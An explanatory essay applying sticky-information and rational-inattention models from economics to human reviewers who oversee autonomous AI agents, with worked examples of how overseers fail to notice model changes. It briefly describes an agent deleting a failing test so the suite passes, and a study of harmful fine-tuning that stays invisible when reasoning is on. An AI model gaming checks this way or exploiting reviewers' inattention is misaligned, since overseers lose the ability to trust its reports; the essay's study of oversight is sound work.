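# Measuring information rigidity in human reviewers who oversee autonomous AI agents

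## What an overseer of an AI agent sees, believes and does

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that chooses its own steps as it works on a task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a person. For example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip transcribes each one, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

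*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The overseer, or reviewer, is often the person who gave the agent its task, so oversight competes for time with the work they wanted help with.

Overseers base their beliefs about how reliable their agent is on its past work, but the agent may have changed since. One could in principle measure how quickly people correct such beliefs, and economists have spent two decades measuring something closely related in people who forecast inflation.

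### Approving actions, reviewing finished work, reading logs

A permission prompt is an agent's request that a person approve one action before it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, an agent for programmers, has a Manual mode in which it stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan. It reads the files and writes out what it intends to do, and edits normally stay blocked until the person agrees. The person then chooses whether to let the agent run or check each edit as it comes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer such requests. The answers depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well the person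 knew the agent and the environment in which the agent was running.

Reviewing finished work comes later and covers more at once. Software reviewers usually do this through a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project's main code. The author, human or agent, makes the changes on a separate branch, so the main version stays the same until somebody accepts them. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the reviewer sees a description and discussion, the history of the branch, the results of automated tests, and the "diff", a line-by-line display of what the author added and removed. The reviewer then comments, asks for corrections or merges the changes.

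Logs record the steps that led to the result. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the Copilot agent's session log contains the model's reasoning and the tools it used to understand the code, change it and check the changes. Each of the agent's commits links to the log, so a reviewer or auditor can trace months later why the agent made the change. A person can also read the log while the agent is working, and redirect or stop the agent.

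In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found two kinds of oversight that happen before the agent starts: setting limits and drawing up a plan with the agent. The developers based their limits on failures they had already met or could imagine, so a list of forbidden commands partly reflects what someone believed about an older agent.

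The balance between the forms of oversight is shifting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve each action when agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends approval checkpoints matched to the risk, monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems, and it recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated their reliability. That is sensible, but requirements relaxed because of an agent's past record stay relaxed until somebody reconsiders them.

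### From evidence to action

Suppose an agent cannot get a test to pass on Monday and deletes the test. The session log records the deletion, so evidence is now available. On Thursday the reviewer opens the log and sees the deletion. They may dismiss it as a fluke, or they may change their view of the agent and conclude that it tends to do this sort of thing. The following week, they may act on that view by checking every edit to the test files. People call all four events "noticing", but they can happen days apart, and any of them can fail to happen.

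Overseers leave much of the available evidence unread. In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seventeen developers who used agents heavily, twelve of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent work, most never looked for its reasoning, and they skimmed the logs they did open. The researchers suspect that the developers skipped monitoring because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly. If so, skipping it made more sense then than it does for agents that now run for hours. Volume is another obstacle because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, an agent produces reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

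Reviewers who do look may not change their view either, because people often check a substitute for what the agent actually did. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had then done, and others took passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Both shortcuts would miss the deletion in the Monday example. The agent wrote its plan before it ran into trouble, and the tests pass because one of them is gone.

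Reviewers' actions do not always follow their opinion of an agent. Salerno and colleagues report that the scrutiny people apply depends on time pressure and the importance of the task as well as on trust, so a reviewer can come to think worse of an agent and still approve its requests because a deadline is near. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since fatigue could also produce them. Behaviour can also change while opinion stays the same. In August 2026, Claude Code began opening new sessions on several plans in a mode where a second model checks actions instead of the person, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains. The number of human approvals could fall sharply after that date, but the drop would not show that users had changed their minds about the agent.

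There is a feedback loop here too. If trust lowers scrutiny, an overseer who thinks well of an agent sees less of the evidence that could show they are wrong, so a favourable view would last longer than an unfavourable one. Salerno and colleagues did not set out to measure the strength of this effect.

### How an agent changes while the view stays put

This matters mainly because agents change. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. A change to any of these can change what the agent does. For example, an expense agent that could only read receipts can make payments once somebody connects it to the payment system. An agent's behavior can also change when a user moves it from routine repairs to an unfamiliar kind of task.

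Suppliers sometimes change an agent without the user doing anything. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes from the spring of 2026. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour, so the agent continued working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. On April 16, it added an instruction to be brief, which, combined with other changes, made the code worse. The company notified users of the lowered default in a dialog inside the product, and most of them kept the new setting.

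According to that account, complaints reached the company from early March, but its engineers at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither the engineers' own use of the product nor their test suites initially reproduced the problems. The company fixed or reversed the last of the three changes on April 20. A single reviewer who sees only one project's tasks is much less able to tell a real decline from normal variation.

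Outsiders who test systematically do detect such changes. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Most answers held steady, but three changes in the underlying services shifted answers while leaving little or no trace in the interface. On six days within one week in September, for instance, one model gave a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its judgments shifted on exactly those days. The study tested chatbots on policy questions, so its results don't provide a failure rate for agents. The effort required is still relevant to overseeing agents, because the study took 600 runs of fixed prompts, which no working overseer performs.

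Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models without changing their names. Kaplan also trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When up to three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the answers did differ, and the difference grew steadily with the share of harmful advice. Operators routinely turn reasoning down to save time and money. A model can therefore change without any visible sign until someone later alters a setting, and the overseer is not at fault for failing to notice the change sooner.

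The basic problem predates agents. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagined a doctor who works for a year with a system that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy, and who learns that its advice on elderly patients is sound. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor's decisions about those patients may get worse, because the doctor has learned to trust the system's advice on them.

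In one experiment, paid online workers judged whether objects were defective with the help of an AI adviser. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. Since the adviser was right 80% of the time, blind acceptance also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could make money only by learning where the adviser went wrong, such as on blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, the experimenters raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced errors in cases where workers had learned to trust the adviser, teams did worse than those whose adviser had never improved, because the workers had to relearn where the errors lay. These workers found out after every round whether they had chosen well. Few overseers of agents get such feedback, so the workers' task was, if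 anything, easier than theirs.

### Ten reviewers and a model change

In a hypothetical example, ten reviewers oversee the same coding agent, and each correctly believes that it fails on 2% of its tasks. The supplier then replaces the model behind the agent, and the true failure rate immediately rises to 8%. Over the next hundred tasks, the reviewers expect about two failures, but the agent fails about eight times.

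The change is large but easy to miss. A reviewer who inspects ten tasks after the switch and judges them all correctly has a 43% chance of finding no failures (0.92^10). If ten reviewers each inspect a different batch of ten tasks, on average about four of them will find none.

A reviewer's *belief*, or view, is the probability they attach to a bad outcome, which in this example is 2% for the next task. The *forecast error* is the outcome minus the forecast. In the first quarter of 2021, US professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.2% over the following year. *Deep-π* (2026), a paper on estimating the trend of inflation, reports that the outcome was 7.3%, so their error was 5.1 percentage points. The error on a single agent task is not very informative, because the task either fails or does not. Averaged over many tasks after the model change, the reviewers' error is 8 − 2 = 6 points.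 The *forecast revision* is the new forecast minus the previous one. A reviewer who moves from 2% to 4% has revised by 2 points and still has an average error of 4 points.

How far should a reviewer move? Bayesian updating is the standard answer from probability theory: weigh what you believed before by how well it predicted what you have now seen. Say that a reviewer's 2% rests on a record of 100 tasks with 2 failures, and that they now inspect 50 new tasks and find 4 failures, which is exactly 8%. If they treat old and new tasks as equally informative, they can simply pool them:

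new view = (2 + 4) / (100 + 50) = 4%

This follows exactly from Bayes' theorem if the reviewer's uncertainty about the failure rate follows a beta distribution. The reviewer has looked at everything and made no arithmetic mistakes, but has closed only a third of the gap. A single failure would have raised their estimate from 2% to just under 3%, and a single success would have barely changed it.

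The result depends heavily on what the reviewer knows about the change. A reviewer who has heard that there is a new model has reason to discount the old record. If they count those 100 tasks as only 25, with half a failure among them, the same 50 inspections give an estimate of (0.5 + 4) / (25 + 50) = 6%. A colleague who never opened the new tasks still estimates 2%. All three estimates lag behind the true rate for different reasons, and only the colleague's lags because they didn't inspect the new tasks.

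Economists call this kind of lag information rigidity. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a way to measure it and found it to be pervasive among professional forecasters and other groups, in the United States and across countries. For the ten reviewers, the corresponding measures are the updating rate, which is the proportion who update their view in a given week, and how far each reviewer's view moves. Forecasters in such surveys give a number at regular intervals, so their errors and revisions can be calculated by subtraction. Overseers of agents mostly leave approvals, comments and merged changes, so researchers would have to infer the numbers from those or ask overseers for them directly. No published study appears to have done either for overseers at work.

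## Sticky information: how often beliefs are updated

A reviewer who never opens the new tasks keeps believing the figure is 2%, whatever the agent does. In 2002 the economists Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis modelled a population that behaves like this most of the time, to explain why prices respond so slowly to monetary policy. They proposed that learning about the economy and working out what the news implies takes time and effort, so people do it only now and then and rely on old information in between.

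### Rare but complete updates

In the model, everyone has the same probability, 1 − λ, of updating in any given period. Those who update learn everything there is to know and form the best possible forecast. The others, a share λ of the population, keep the belief they had. The chance does not depend on how long someone has already waited or on what has happened in the meantime, so the average wait between updates is 1/(1 − λ) periods. (The notation varies. In a later model of the whole economy, Mankiw and Reis use λ for the share of firms that *do* update.)

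Suppose λ is 0.7 per week for the ten reviewers whose agent's failure rate rose from 2% to 8% of tasks. On average, three of the ten look properly in the first week and raise their estimate straight to 8%. In the second week, three-tenths of the remaining seven do the same, and so on.

| Weeks since the change | Reviewers still at 2% | Average belief | Average error | Revision that week | Error ÷ revision |
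|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2% | 6 points | – | – |
| 1 | 7 | 3.8% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.06% | 2.94 | 1.26 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.94% | 2.06 | 0.88 | 2.33 |

After one week, seven people in this group believe 2% and three believe 8%. The average is 3.8%, which nobody ever believes, and it moves smoothly only because individuals switch at different times. The average error halves in just under two weeks, but the wait between updates averages three and a third weeks, and after five weeks one or two of the ten will still not have looked. A reassuring group average is not much use if those one or two approve the agent's riskiest actions.

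Mankiw and Reis assume that people who update their beliefs learn the true value, which is optimistic. A reviewer who inspected fifty new tasks and pooled them with the old record reached an estimate of only 4%, when the true rate was 8%.

### Recovering λ from errors and revisions

Every row of the table's last column is 2.33, which is 0.7/0.3, or λ/(1 − λ). Coibion and Gorodnichenko showed that this relationship holds in general, so a researcher can estimate λ without observing anyone update.

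Let x be the outcome that people are forecasting, Fₜ their average forecast of it in period t, and Eₜ the forecast that a fully informed person would make in that period. A share 1 − λ of people updated just now and hold Eₜ. A share (1 − λ)λ last updated one period ago and still hold Eₜ₋₁, and so on back in time:

Fₜ = (1 − λ)(Eₜ + λEₜ₋₁ + λ²Eₜ₋₂ + …)

The previous period's average has the same form, starting one step earlier:

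Fₜ₋₁ = (1 − λ)(Eₜ₋₁ + λEₜ₋₂ + …)

Multiplying the second line by λ gives everything in the first line except its opening term. The long sum therefore collapses:

Fₜ = (1 − λ)Eₜ + λFₜ₋₁

In words, today's average belief is a mixture of the best current forecast and yesterday's average belief. In the first week of the example, it is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8. Subtracting (1 − λ)Fₜ from both sides and rearranging gives

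(1 − λ)(Eₜ − Fₜ) = λ(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁)

Nobody observes Eₜ. But the outcome equals the fully informed forecast plus a surprise, v, that no one could have predicted in period t, so x − v can take its place:

x − Fₜ = [λ/(1 − λ)] × (Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + v

The left side is the average forecast error, and the bracketed term on the right is the slope on the average revision. Because v is unrelated to anything people knew at the time, an ordinary regression of errors on revisions recovers this slope, β. Then λ = β/(1 + β), and the average wait is 1 + β periods.

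When the average forecast rises, some people have updated their forecasts and others have not yet, so the size of the rise indicates how much further the average will move. If λ = 0, everyone is up to date, so the slope is zero and nothing predicts the errors. The slope rises steeply as updating becomes rarer, from 1 at λ = 0.5 to 9 at λ = 0.9.

The relation holds only for averages, because someone who has just updated makes no predictable error and someone who has not updated has made no revision. Both forecasts must also concern the same outcome, so a researcher studying overseers would have to ask them in two successive weeks about, for example, the agent's failure rate in the last week of the month.

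### Half a year between updates

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the regression to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists in the United States. For 1969 to 2010, they compared the average forecast of inflation over the current and next three quarters with the figures available a year after the forecast period. The slope was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. This implies a λ of about 0.55 per quarter and an average wait of 2.23 quarters, or six to seven months, between updates.

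The estimate is imprecise, and two standard errors either side of the slope give a wait of between just under four months and nearly ten. Pooling more variables narrowed the range and shortened the wait. The wait was about four months when output, industrial production, housing starts and unemployment were added, and about five with a wider set of variables available since 1981. Forecasts from twelve industrialised countries gave almost the same figure as the wider American set, although the slope ranged from 0.3 in Canada to nearly 1 in Spain. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* also reports a positive relation between average errors and earlier average revisions, for both unemployment and inflation.

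If old information fully explains forecasters' errors, as the model assumes, the current and previous forecasts should have equal and opposite coefficients in the regression. The estimates were close to that (1.24 and −1.27). Past inflation, interest rates and oil prices had predicted forecasters' errors in earlier tests, but no longer did so reliably once the regression included the forecast revision. Unemployment still did, which the model does not explain.

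A positive slope can have causes other than infrequent updating. People may all update every quarter but only part of the way, as in the noisy-information model. Forecasters may also know the news but change their published numbers slowly to avoid looking erratic to clients. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that a penalty for revising forecasts produces exactly the same equation, with the size of the penalty as the slope.

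To test this, they compared groups with different reputations to protect. Academic economists, whose forecasts are entirely public, had a lower slope than economists at commercial banks, the opposite of what the reputation explanation predicts. Households in the University of Michigan's consumer survey, who answer anonymously, also had a positive slope, though a smaller one. The household result seems stronger, since banks and universities differ in many ways besides their concern for reputation.

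Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, had earlier studied a situation that looks more like the replacement of a model. They identified shocks to monetary policy, technology and oil prices, and tracked the average error in inflation forecasts after each one. In the sticky-information model, that error, relative to the change in inflation, shrinks by the factor λ every period, as in the table. The errors took six months to a year to halve, and professionals corrected theirs no faster than consumers did. Expertise alone is therefore not a good reason to assume that overseers update quickly.

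### Counting revisions instead

A simpler approach is to count how many forecasters revise their forecasts. Philippe Andrade and Hervé Le Bihan did this with a European survey of professionals. About 75% revised in a given quarter, according to Coibion and Gorodnichenko's account of the work. Taken at face value, the roughly 25% who did not revise imply a λ of 0.25 and an average of four months between updates. That λ would imply a regression slope of 0.33, about a quarter of the American estimate.

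Some of that gap arises because the two studies covered different forecasters and different years. Sheng and Wallen's *Information Rigidity in Macroeconomic Forecasts* applied both methods to the same monthly forecasts for the G7 countries from 1990 to 2012. Counting gave an average of two to three months between updates. The regression gave two to three months for inflation and two to four for output, so the two methods produce similar results on the same data.

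These waits are also much shorter than those estimated from quarterly surveys, which Sheng and Wallen attribute partly to how often the surveys are run. A quarterly survey cannot detect a wait of less than a quarter. When they kept only two of each year's monthly surveys, the apparent wait grew by about five months, though the forecasters and their forecasts were the same. An updating rate for overseers would be just as sensitive to how often they were asked.

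The rest of the difference arises because the two methods define an update differently. A count gives a change of 0.1 points the same weight as a change of 2 points. Suppose that all ten reviewers had moved from 2% to 3.8% in the first week, instead of three moving to 8%. Counting would show that all ten updated, but the regression would still give λ = 0.7, because the average error and the average revision are the same in both cases. Counting therefore overstates how up to date people are when they adjust by too little.

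Professional forecasters have reason to make small revisions that reflect no news, so that clients see a fresh number. Sheng and Wallen point this out and ignore any revision smaller than about 0.1 points. A forecaster may also study all the new data, conclude that the old number was right, and be wrongly counted as inattentive. Sheng and Wallen concede that they cannot detect such cases. These could be the most common cases for overseers, since most reviews of a reliable agent should leave the reviewer's opinion roughly unchanged.

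### When people start paying attention

Mankiw and Reis treat λ as a constant, but the evidence suggests that it varies. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated the slope separately for each quarter and smoothed the results. Rigidity fell from the late 1960s to the early 1980s, as the American economy became more volatile, and reached its lowest point in 1983–84. It then rose steadily over the next two decades, during the long economic calm known as the Great Moderation. They interpret this pattern as a change in attention: forecasters had less reason to follow the economy closely when little was happening, so they would have been less prepared for any given shock. The data cover one country and, in effect, one cycle, so other slow changes over the same years could have contributed.

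Recessions provide more cases. On average, rigidity was still high when a recession began, then declined. One to two years after the start, the forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of fully informed people. Rigidity stayed low for about two years before rising again. Sheng and Wallen likewise found forecasters in the G7 more attentive during recessions and when financial markets were volatile. The delay is worrying for anyone hoping that overseers will notice a decline when it matters, because the forecasters became attentive only after the recession was well under way.

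Forecasters reacted very differently to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In August of that year, their average forecast for American output growth in the first quarter of 2002 was about 2%. In a special survey in October it was −0.5%, but by February they had raised their growth forecasts substantially. Over the three quarters after the attacks, the usual link between revisions and later errors disappeared, and in the American data it reversed, which suggests that forecasters overshot. Everybody had seen the same event on the same day, so the news did not spread slowly from attentive forecasters to inattentive ones.

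Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025), in *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations*, ran an experiment on the decision to update. They asked households in the United States (December 2022) and Germany (July 2023) what inflation would be over the next twelve months. They then randomly varied the information each person saw and asked whether the person would like to adjust the answer. Some Americans saw only the average professional forecast of 3.7%. Others also saw a narrow band around it (most responses between 2.9% and 4.8%) or a wide one (1.7% to 7.1%). A control group saw nothing new, and another group read an irrelevant fact about population growth.

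| Message | Revised, US | Revised, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 24% | 38% |
| Irrelevant fact | 32% | 39% |
| Average forecast only | 63% | 70% |
| Average with wide band | 45% | 70% |
| Average with narrow band | 62% | 77% |

Many people did not revise their beliefs at all, although under Bayesian updating everyone should revise at least slightly, and those who saw the wide band should revise less. The width of the band affected how many people revised, but among those who did, Eva and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the size of the change. This resembles the jumps that Mankiw and Reis assumed, except that the chance of a jump depends on the evidence.

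In the first row, a quarter of the Americans and more than a third of the Germans changed their answer after receiving no new information. Counting changes alone would therefore overstate how often people update their beliefs in response to information.

People were also more likely to revise when their own forecast was far from the professionals', particularly if it was too low. In the United States, each additional percentage point of distance raised the chance of revising by 16 percentage points for people below the professional forecast and by 2 for people above it. In Germany the figures were about 5 and 3. Higher inflation is bad news for most households, so by analogy an overseer might give up an overly favourable view of an agent more readily than an overly harsh one. That would help oversight, but the experiment showed people the evidence and asked whether they wanted to respond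 to it, whereas an overseer usually has to look for it.

Eva and colleagues account for these patterns with a model in which the chance of updating depends on what is at stake:

odds of updating = baseline odds × e^(L/θ)

Here L is the loss from keeping the old belief, minus the trouble of changing it, and θ is the cost of information. With a baseline chance of updating of 30%, as for the ten reviewers, the chance rises to 54% when L equals θ and to 76% when L is twice θ. If the old belief is nearly right, L is negative because changing it is not worth the trouble, and at L = −θ the chance falls to 14%. The formula applies only if some cue tracks the size of the mistake before the person has looked into it. Households get such a cue from rising prices every time they shop, but a reviewer gets none when an agent deletes a failing test.

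Newer survey data support the same conclusion, though less firmly than Briand, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2025) suggest in *Inflation, Attention and Expectations*. They reran the regression on American professionals' forecasts of inflation one quarter ahead, from 1998 to 2024. The slope was 1.73, so λ was 0.63 and the average wait between updates was just over eight months. When they added a measure of attention, the share of *Wall Street Journal* headlines that mentioned inflation, the slope fell to 0.88 and λ to 0.47, which corresponds to a wait of five to six months.

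Briand and colleagues conclude that forecasters who pay more attention to economic news update more often, but they did not estimate λ separately for periods of high and low attention. Their regression shows that heavy coverage of inflation was followed by inflation above the forecasts, even after allowing for revisions, so forecasters had not fully absorbed information that was in the newspapers. This result fits with state-dependent updating, but the recessions and the 2001 attacks are better evidence for it.

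### A hypothesis about well-behaved agents

If overseers resemble forecasters, they would update their view of an agent less often after it had behaved well for a long time. This is a hypothesis, since none of these studies involved people overseeing agents, and a calm decade may not affect forecasters in the same way that an uneventful year affects reviewers.

There are still reasons to take it seriously. An agent that fails on 2% of its tasks gives a reviewer little to notice, much as a stable economy gives a forecaster little to notice. A long clean record should also make reviewers surer of their opinion, and Eva and colleagues found that households who were surer of their forecast were less likely to revise it when new information arrived.

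The resulting errors could be large. Suppose that a quiet year lowers the ten reviewers' updating rate from 30% a week to 10%, and the supplier then installs the model that fails on 8% of tasks. Four weeks later, their average belief would be about 4.1%, compared with 6.6% at the old rate. Their average error would take more than six weeks to halve, instead of two.

How the agent fails would also matter. If it wiped a production database, every reviewer would hear of it within a day, and they might overreact, as forecasters did in October 2001. A rise from two to eight routine failures per hundred tasks is more like the first months of a recession, when forecasters were still paying as little attention as before it began.

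## Noisy information and rational inattention: how closely people look

Suppose that all ten reviewers check the agent's work every week after the model change, but only skim a few finished tasks. Each gets a rough impression of how often the agent fails, so none of them immediately raises their estimate of the failure rate from 2% to 8%. This is the noisy-information model, in which beliefs lag because what people see is imprecise. It differs from Mankiw and Reis's model, in which most people would ignore the agent for weeks.

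### Closing part of the gap

Each reviewer has to judge how much of the week's impression reflects the agent and how much reflects luck or hasty reading. Statisticians call this signal extraction. In the standard version, the best answer is a weighted average:

new view = G × (what they saw) + (1 − G) × (old view)

The weight G, called the gain, equals 1 if the evidence is exact and falls as the evidence gets noisier. With a gain of 0.3, a reviewer who starts at 2% and gets an impression of 8% moves to 3.8%. If the reviewer gets the same impression in each of the next two weeks, the belief rises to 5.06% and then 5.94%.

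Sticky information produced the same averages, but there three in ten reviewers updated fully each week, whereas here all ten update three-tenths of the way. As long as individual misreadings cancel out, the average belief follows the same equation as before, with G in place of 1 − λ. Coibion and Gorodnichenko therefore get the same regression of average errors on average revisions, now with a slope of (1 − G)/G, or 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Their slope of 1.23 for American inflation forecasts could also come from forecasters who all updated every quarter with a gain of 1/2.23, or about 0.45.

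Only the averages match, though. After one week of noisy updating, everybody believes something near 3.8% and nobody is left at 2%.

Averaging people's readings does not cancel an error they all share. Shared noise biases the ordinary regression, so Coibion and Gorodnichenko repeated their estimates using instrumental variables, which allow for it, and reached nearly identical conclusions. This is less reassuring for overseers of AI agents, because ten reviewers who all trust the same test suite could easily share most of their errors.

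The size of the gain depends on what people think can change. The reviewer who pooled 50 new tasks with a record of 100 closed a third of the gap, so their gain was 1/3. Another 50 tasks would have had a gain of 1/4, and the next 50 a gain of 1/5, because someone who thinks the agent never changes grows steadily surer. The gain stays constant only if the reviewer expects change, so that old evidence loses its value as fast as new evidence comes in. If the failure rate drifts at random from week to week, the gain settles where

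G²/(1 − G) = (variance of the weekly drift) / (variance of the noise)

A gain of 0.3 is therefore right when the noise variance is nearly eight times the drift variance. A reviewer can also have different gains for different kinds of failure. A crashed build leaves little doubt about what happened, while a deleted test is easy to miss, so the reviewer may learn faster about crashed builds than about deleted tests.

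### A price on attention

So far we have taken the noise as given. The theory of rational inattention treats the amount of noise as a choice, since a reviewer who skims could have read properly. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, limited how much information can pass from what people observe to what they do, and showed that such a limit works much like a signal-extraction problem. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in their review *Rational Inattention*, point out that this original limit was fixed. Many later models instead impose a penalty that grows with the amount of information people take in, so people can look harder when more is at stake.

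A price needs a unit, and the usual one comes from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an action is bad with probability p, its entropy is

H = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The entropy is 0.69 when good and bad are equally likely, but only 0.056 when p is 1%, because a reviewer who guesses "good" will nearly always be right. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, explain the measure through yes-or-no questions. Each question takes effort, and the entropy removed is proportional to the average number of questions a person needs. One question with two equally likely answers removes 0.69 units. A hundred independent actions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, have a total entropy of 5.6 units, so a reviewer who could ask about whole groups at once could sort them all with eight or nine well-chosen questions on average.

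Let κ (kappa) be the cost of removing one unit of uncertainty. In the noisy-information model with normally distributed errors, a week's look with gain G removes −½ ln(1 − G) units. A gain of 0.3 requires removing 0.18 units, and removing twice as much raises the gain to 0.51. The gain then depends on κ and on how harmful a mistake would be, so it is not a fixed trait of the reviewer.

Matějka and McKay worked out what such a person does when choosing between separate options, such as approving and rejecting. Let L be the loss from approving a bad action and c the cost of rejecting a good one, with no loss otherwise. If A is the share of all actions that the reviewer approves, then

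chance of approving a good action = A / [A + (1 − A)e^(−c/κ)]

chance of approving a bad action = A·e^(−L/κ) / [A·e^(−L/κ) + (1 − A)]

A reflects how the reviewer leans before looking, and it depends on the reviewer's prior view, the losses and κ. When attention takes a great deal of effort (large κ), both chances are close to A, so the decision hardly depends on the action. When attention takes little effort, the reviewer is almost always right. Only the ratios L/κ and c/κ matter, so doubling both losses has the same effect as halving κ.

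### When approving unread is the best policy

For some values the best A is exactly 1, and the reviewer approves everything without looking. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the general condition under which an option drops out of consideration. Compare the option with the one the person always takes, raise e to the difference in payoff divided by κ, and average over the possible states of the world. If the average is no more than 1, the option is not worth considering. Rejecting is worse than approving by c when the action is good, and better by L when it is bad, so approving everything unread is optimal when

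(1 − p)e^(−c/κ) + p·e^(L/κ) ≤ 1

With p = 1% and c = κ, this holds for L up to about 4.15κ. If κ is worth ten minutes of the reviewer's time, rejecting a good action also wastes ten minutes, and the reviewer does best to approve without reading any action that would take less than about 41 minutes to fix if it were bad. A careless reviewer would also approve these actions without reading them, so the two look identical here.

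The limit rises slowly as bad actions become rarer. At p = 0.1% it is 6.45κ, so under the condition a reviewer should give some attention to actions whose expected loss is less than a hundredth of κ. This is hard to believe of real reviewing, and it follows from measuring attention by entropy, which treats a question whose answer is almost certain as needing very little attention to settle. Reading a 400-line change takes about as long whether the chance of a fault is 50% or 0.1%. When looking takes a fixed amount of effort, approving without reading is the better choice in more cases than the formula implies.

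### Estimating κ in the laboratory

The choice formula gives researchers a way to recover κ from decisions, provided that they know which actions really were bad:

κ = L / ln(share of bad actions among those rejected ÷ share among those approved)

If 64% of rejected actions and 3.2% of approved ones were bad, the ratio is 20, its natural logarithm is about 3, and κ is about a third of L. One level of stakes is enough to calculate κ. Varying the stakes tests whether κ stays the same, and varying the base rate tests whether reviewers stop looking when the theory predicts they will.

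In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested whether students in New York answered more accurately when the reward was higher. A screen showed 100 balls, 49 or 51 of them red with equal probability, and participants had to say which. They had no time limit and could have counted the balls, though very few did. A correct answer added between 5 and 95 percentage points to their chance of winning $40. Across 52 participants, accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest.

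People look harder when the reward is higher, but much less so than a constant κ implies. In this symmetric task, κ is the reward divided by the log of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which gives about 7 points at the lowest reward and 86 at the highest. If κ had stayed at 7, accuracy at the highest reward would have been almost perfect. These averages mix very different people, some close to guessing at any reward and others nearly always right, but the pattern also appears within individuals. In 221 comparisons of one person at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly less than a constant κ implies 66 times and significantly more 8 times. A κ estimated from reviewers' routine approvals would probably greatly overestimate how carefully they check dangerous actions.

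Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments shows that people choose how closely to look, rather than just receiving a fixed amount of noise. Participants could take a safe payment or an option that was slightly better in one state and worse in the other. In the state where it was better, they chose that option 28% of the time. When Dean and Neligh added a third option that paid well only in the opposite state, this share rose to 56%, because the new option made it worth finding out which state they were in. If the noise were fixed, an extra option could only take choices away from the others.

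The experiment closest to approving without reading varied how often each answer was correct. The theory predicts whether each person should stop looking when one answer becomes much more likely, based on their accuracy when both were equally likely. Among those who should have stopped, only 27% to 35% always gave the likely answer, compared with 0% to 13% of the rest. When the rare answer was correct on 15% of screens, participants chose it on 49% of those screens and 9% of the others, so many of them were clearly still looking. They were right about 85% of the time, the same as if they had always given the common answer.

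On this evidence, people keep looking for longer than is optimal under the theory. But the experimenters showed them every screen, while a reviewer has to open the log themselves.

Entropy also doesn't account for how hard two things are to tell apart. In a last experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from the 50–50 mark. Dean and Neligh got a better fit with cost functions that allow for such differences and for a weaker response to incentives. A subtly wrong database query is harder to spot than a command to delete the database, even if both are equally likely and equally harmful, so no single κ would describe a reviewer's attention to both.

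### How a reviewer gets stuck

Suppose the ten reviewers, who accept or send back finished tasks, lose 3κ when they accept a failed task and κ when they send back a good one. They then meet the condition for not looking whenever they believe the failure rate is below 3.2%. If they believe it is 2%, they accept everything unread. If the true rate then rises to 8%, a reviewer who knew this would start looking, catch 63% of the failures and wrongly send back 3% of the good tasks. The ten don't know, so eight failures per hundred tasks get through instead of about three. Because they learned about failures by looking and have stopped, they get no evidence that could make them start again.

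This is the inattention trap. It holds best for quiet failures, such as the deleted test.

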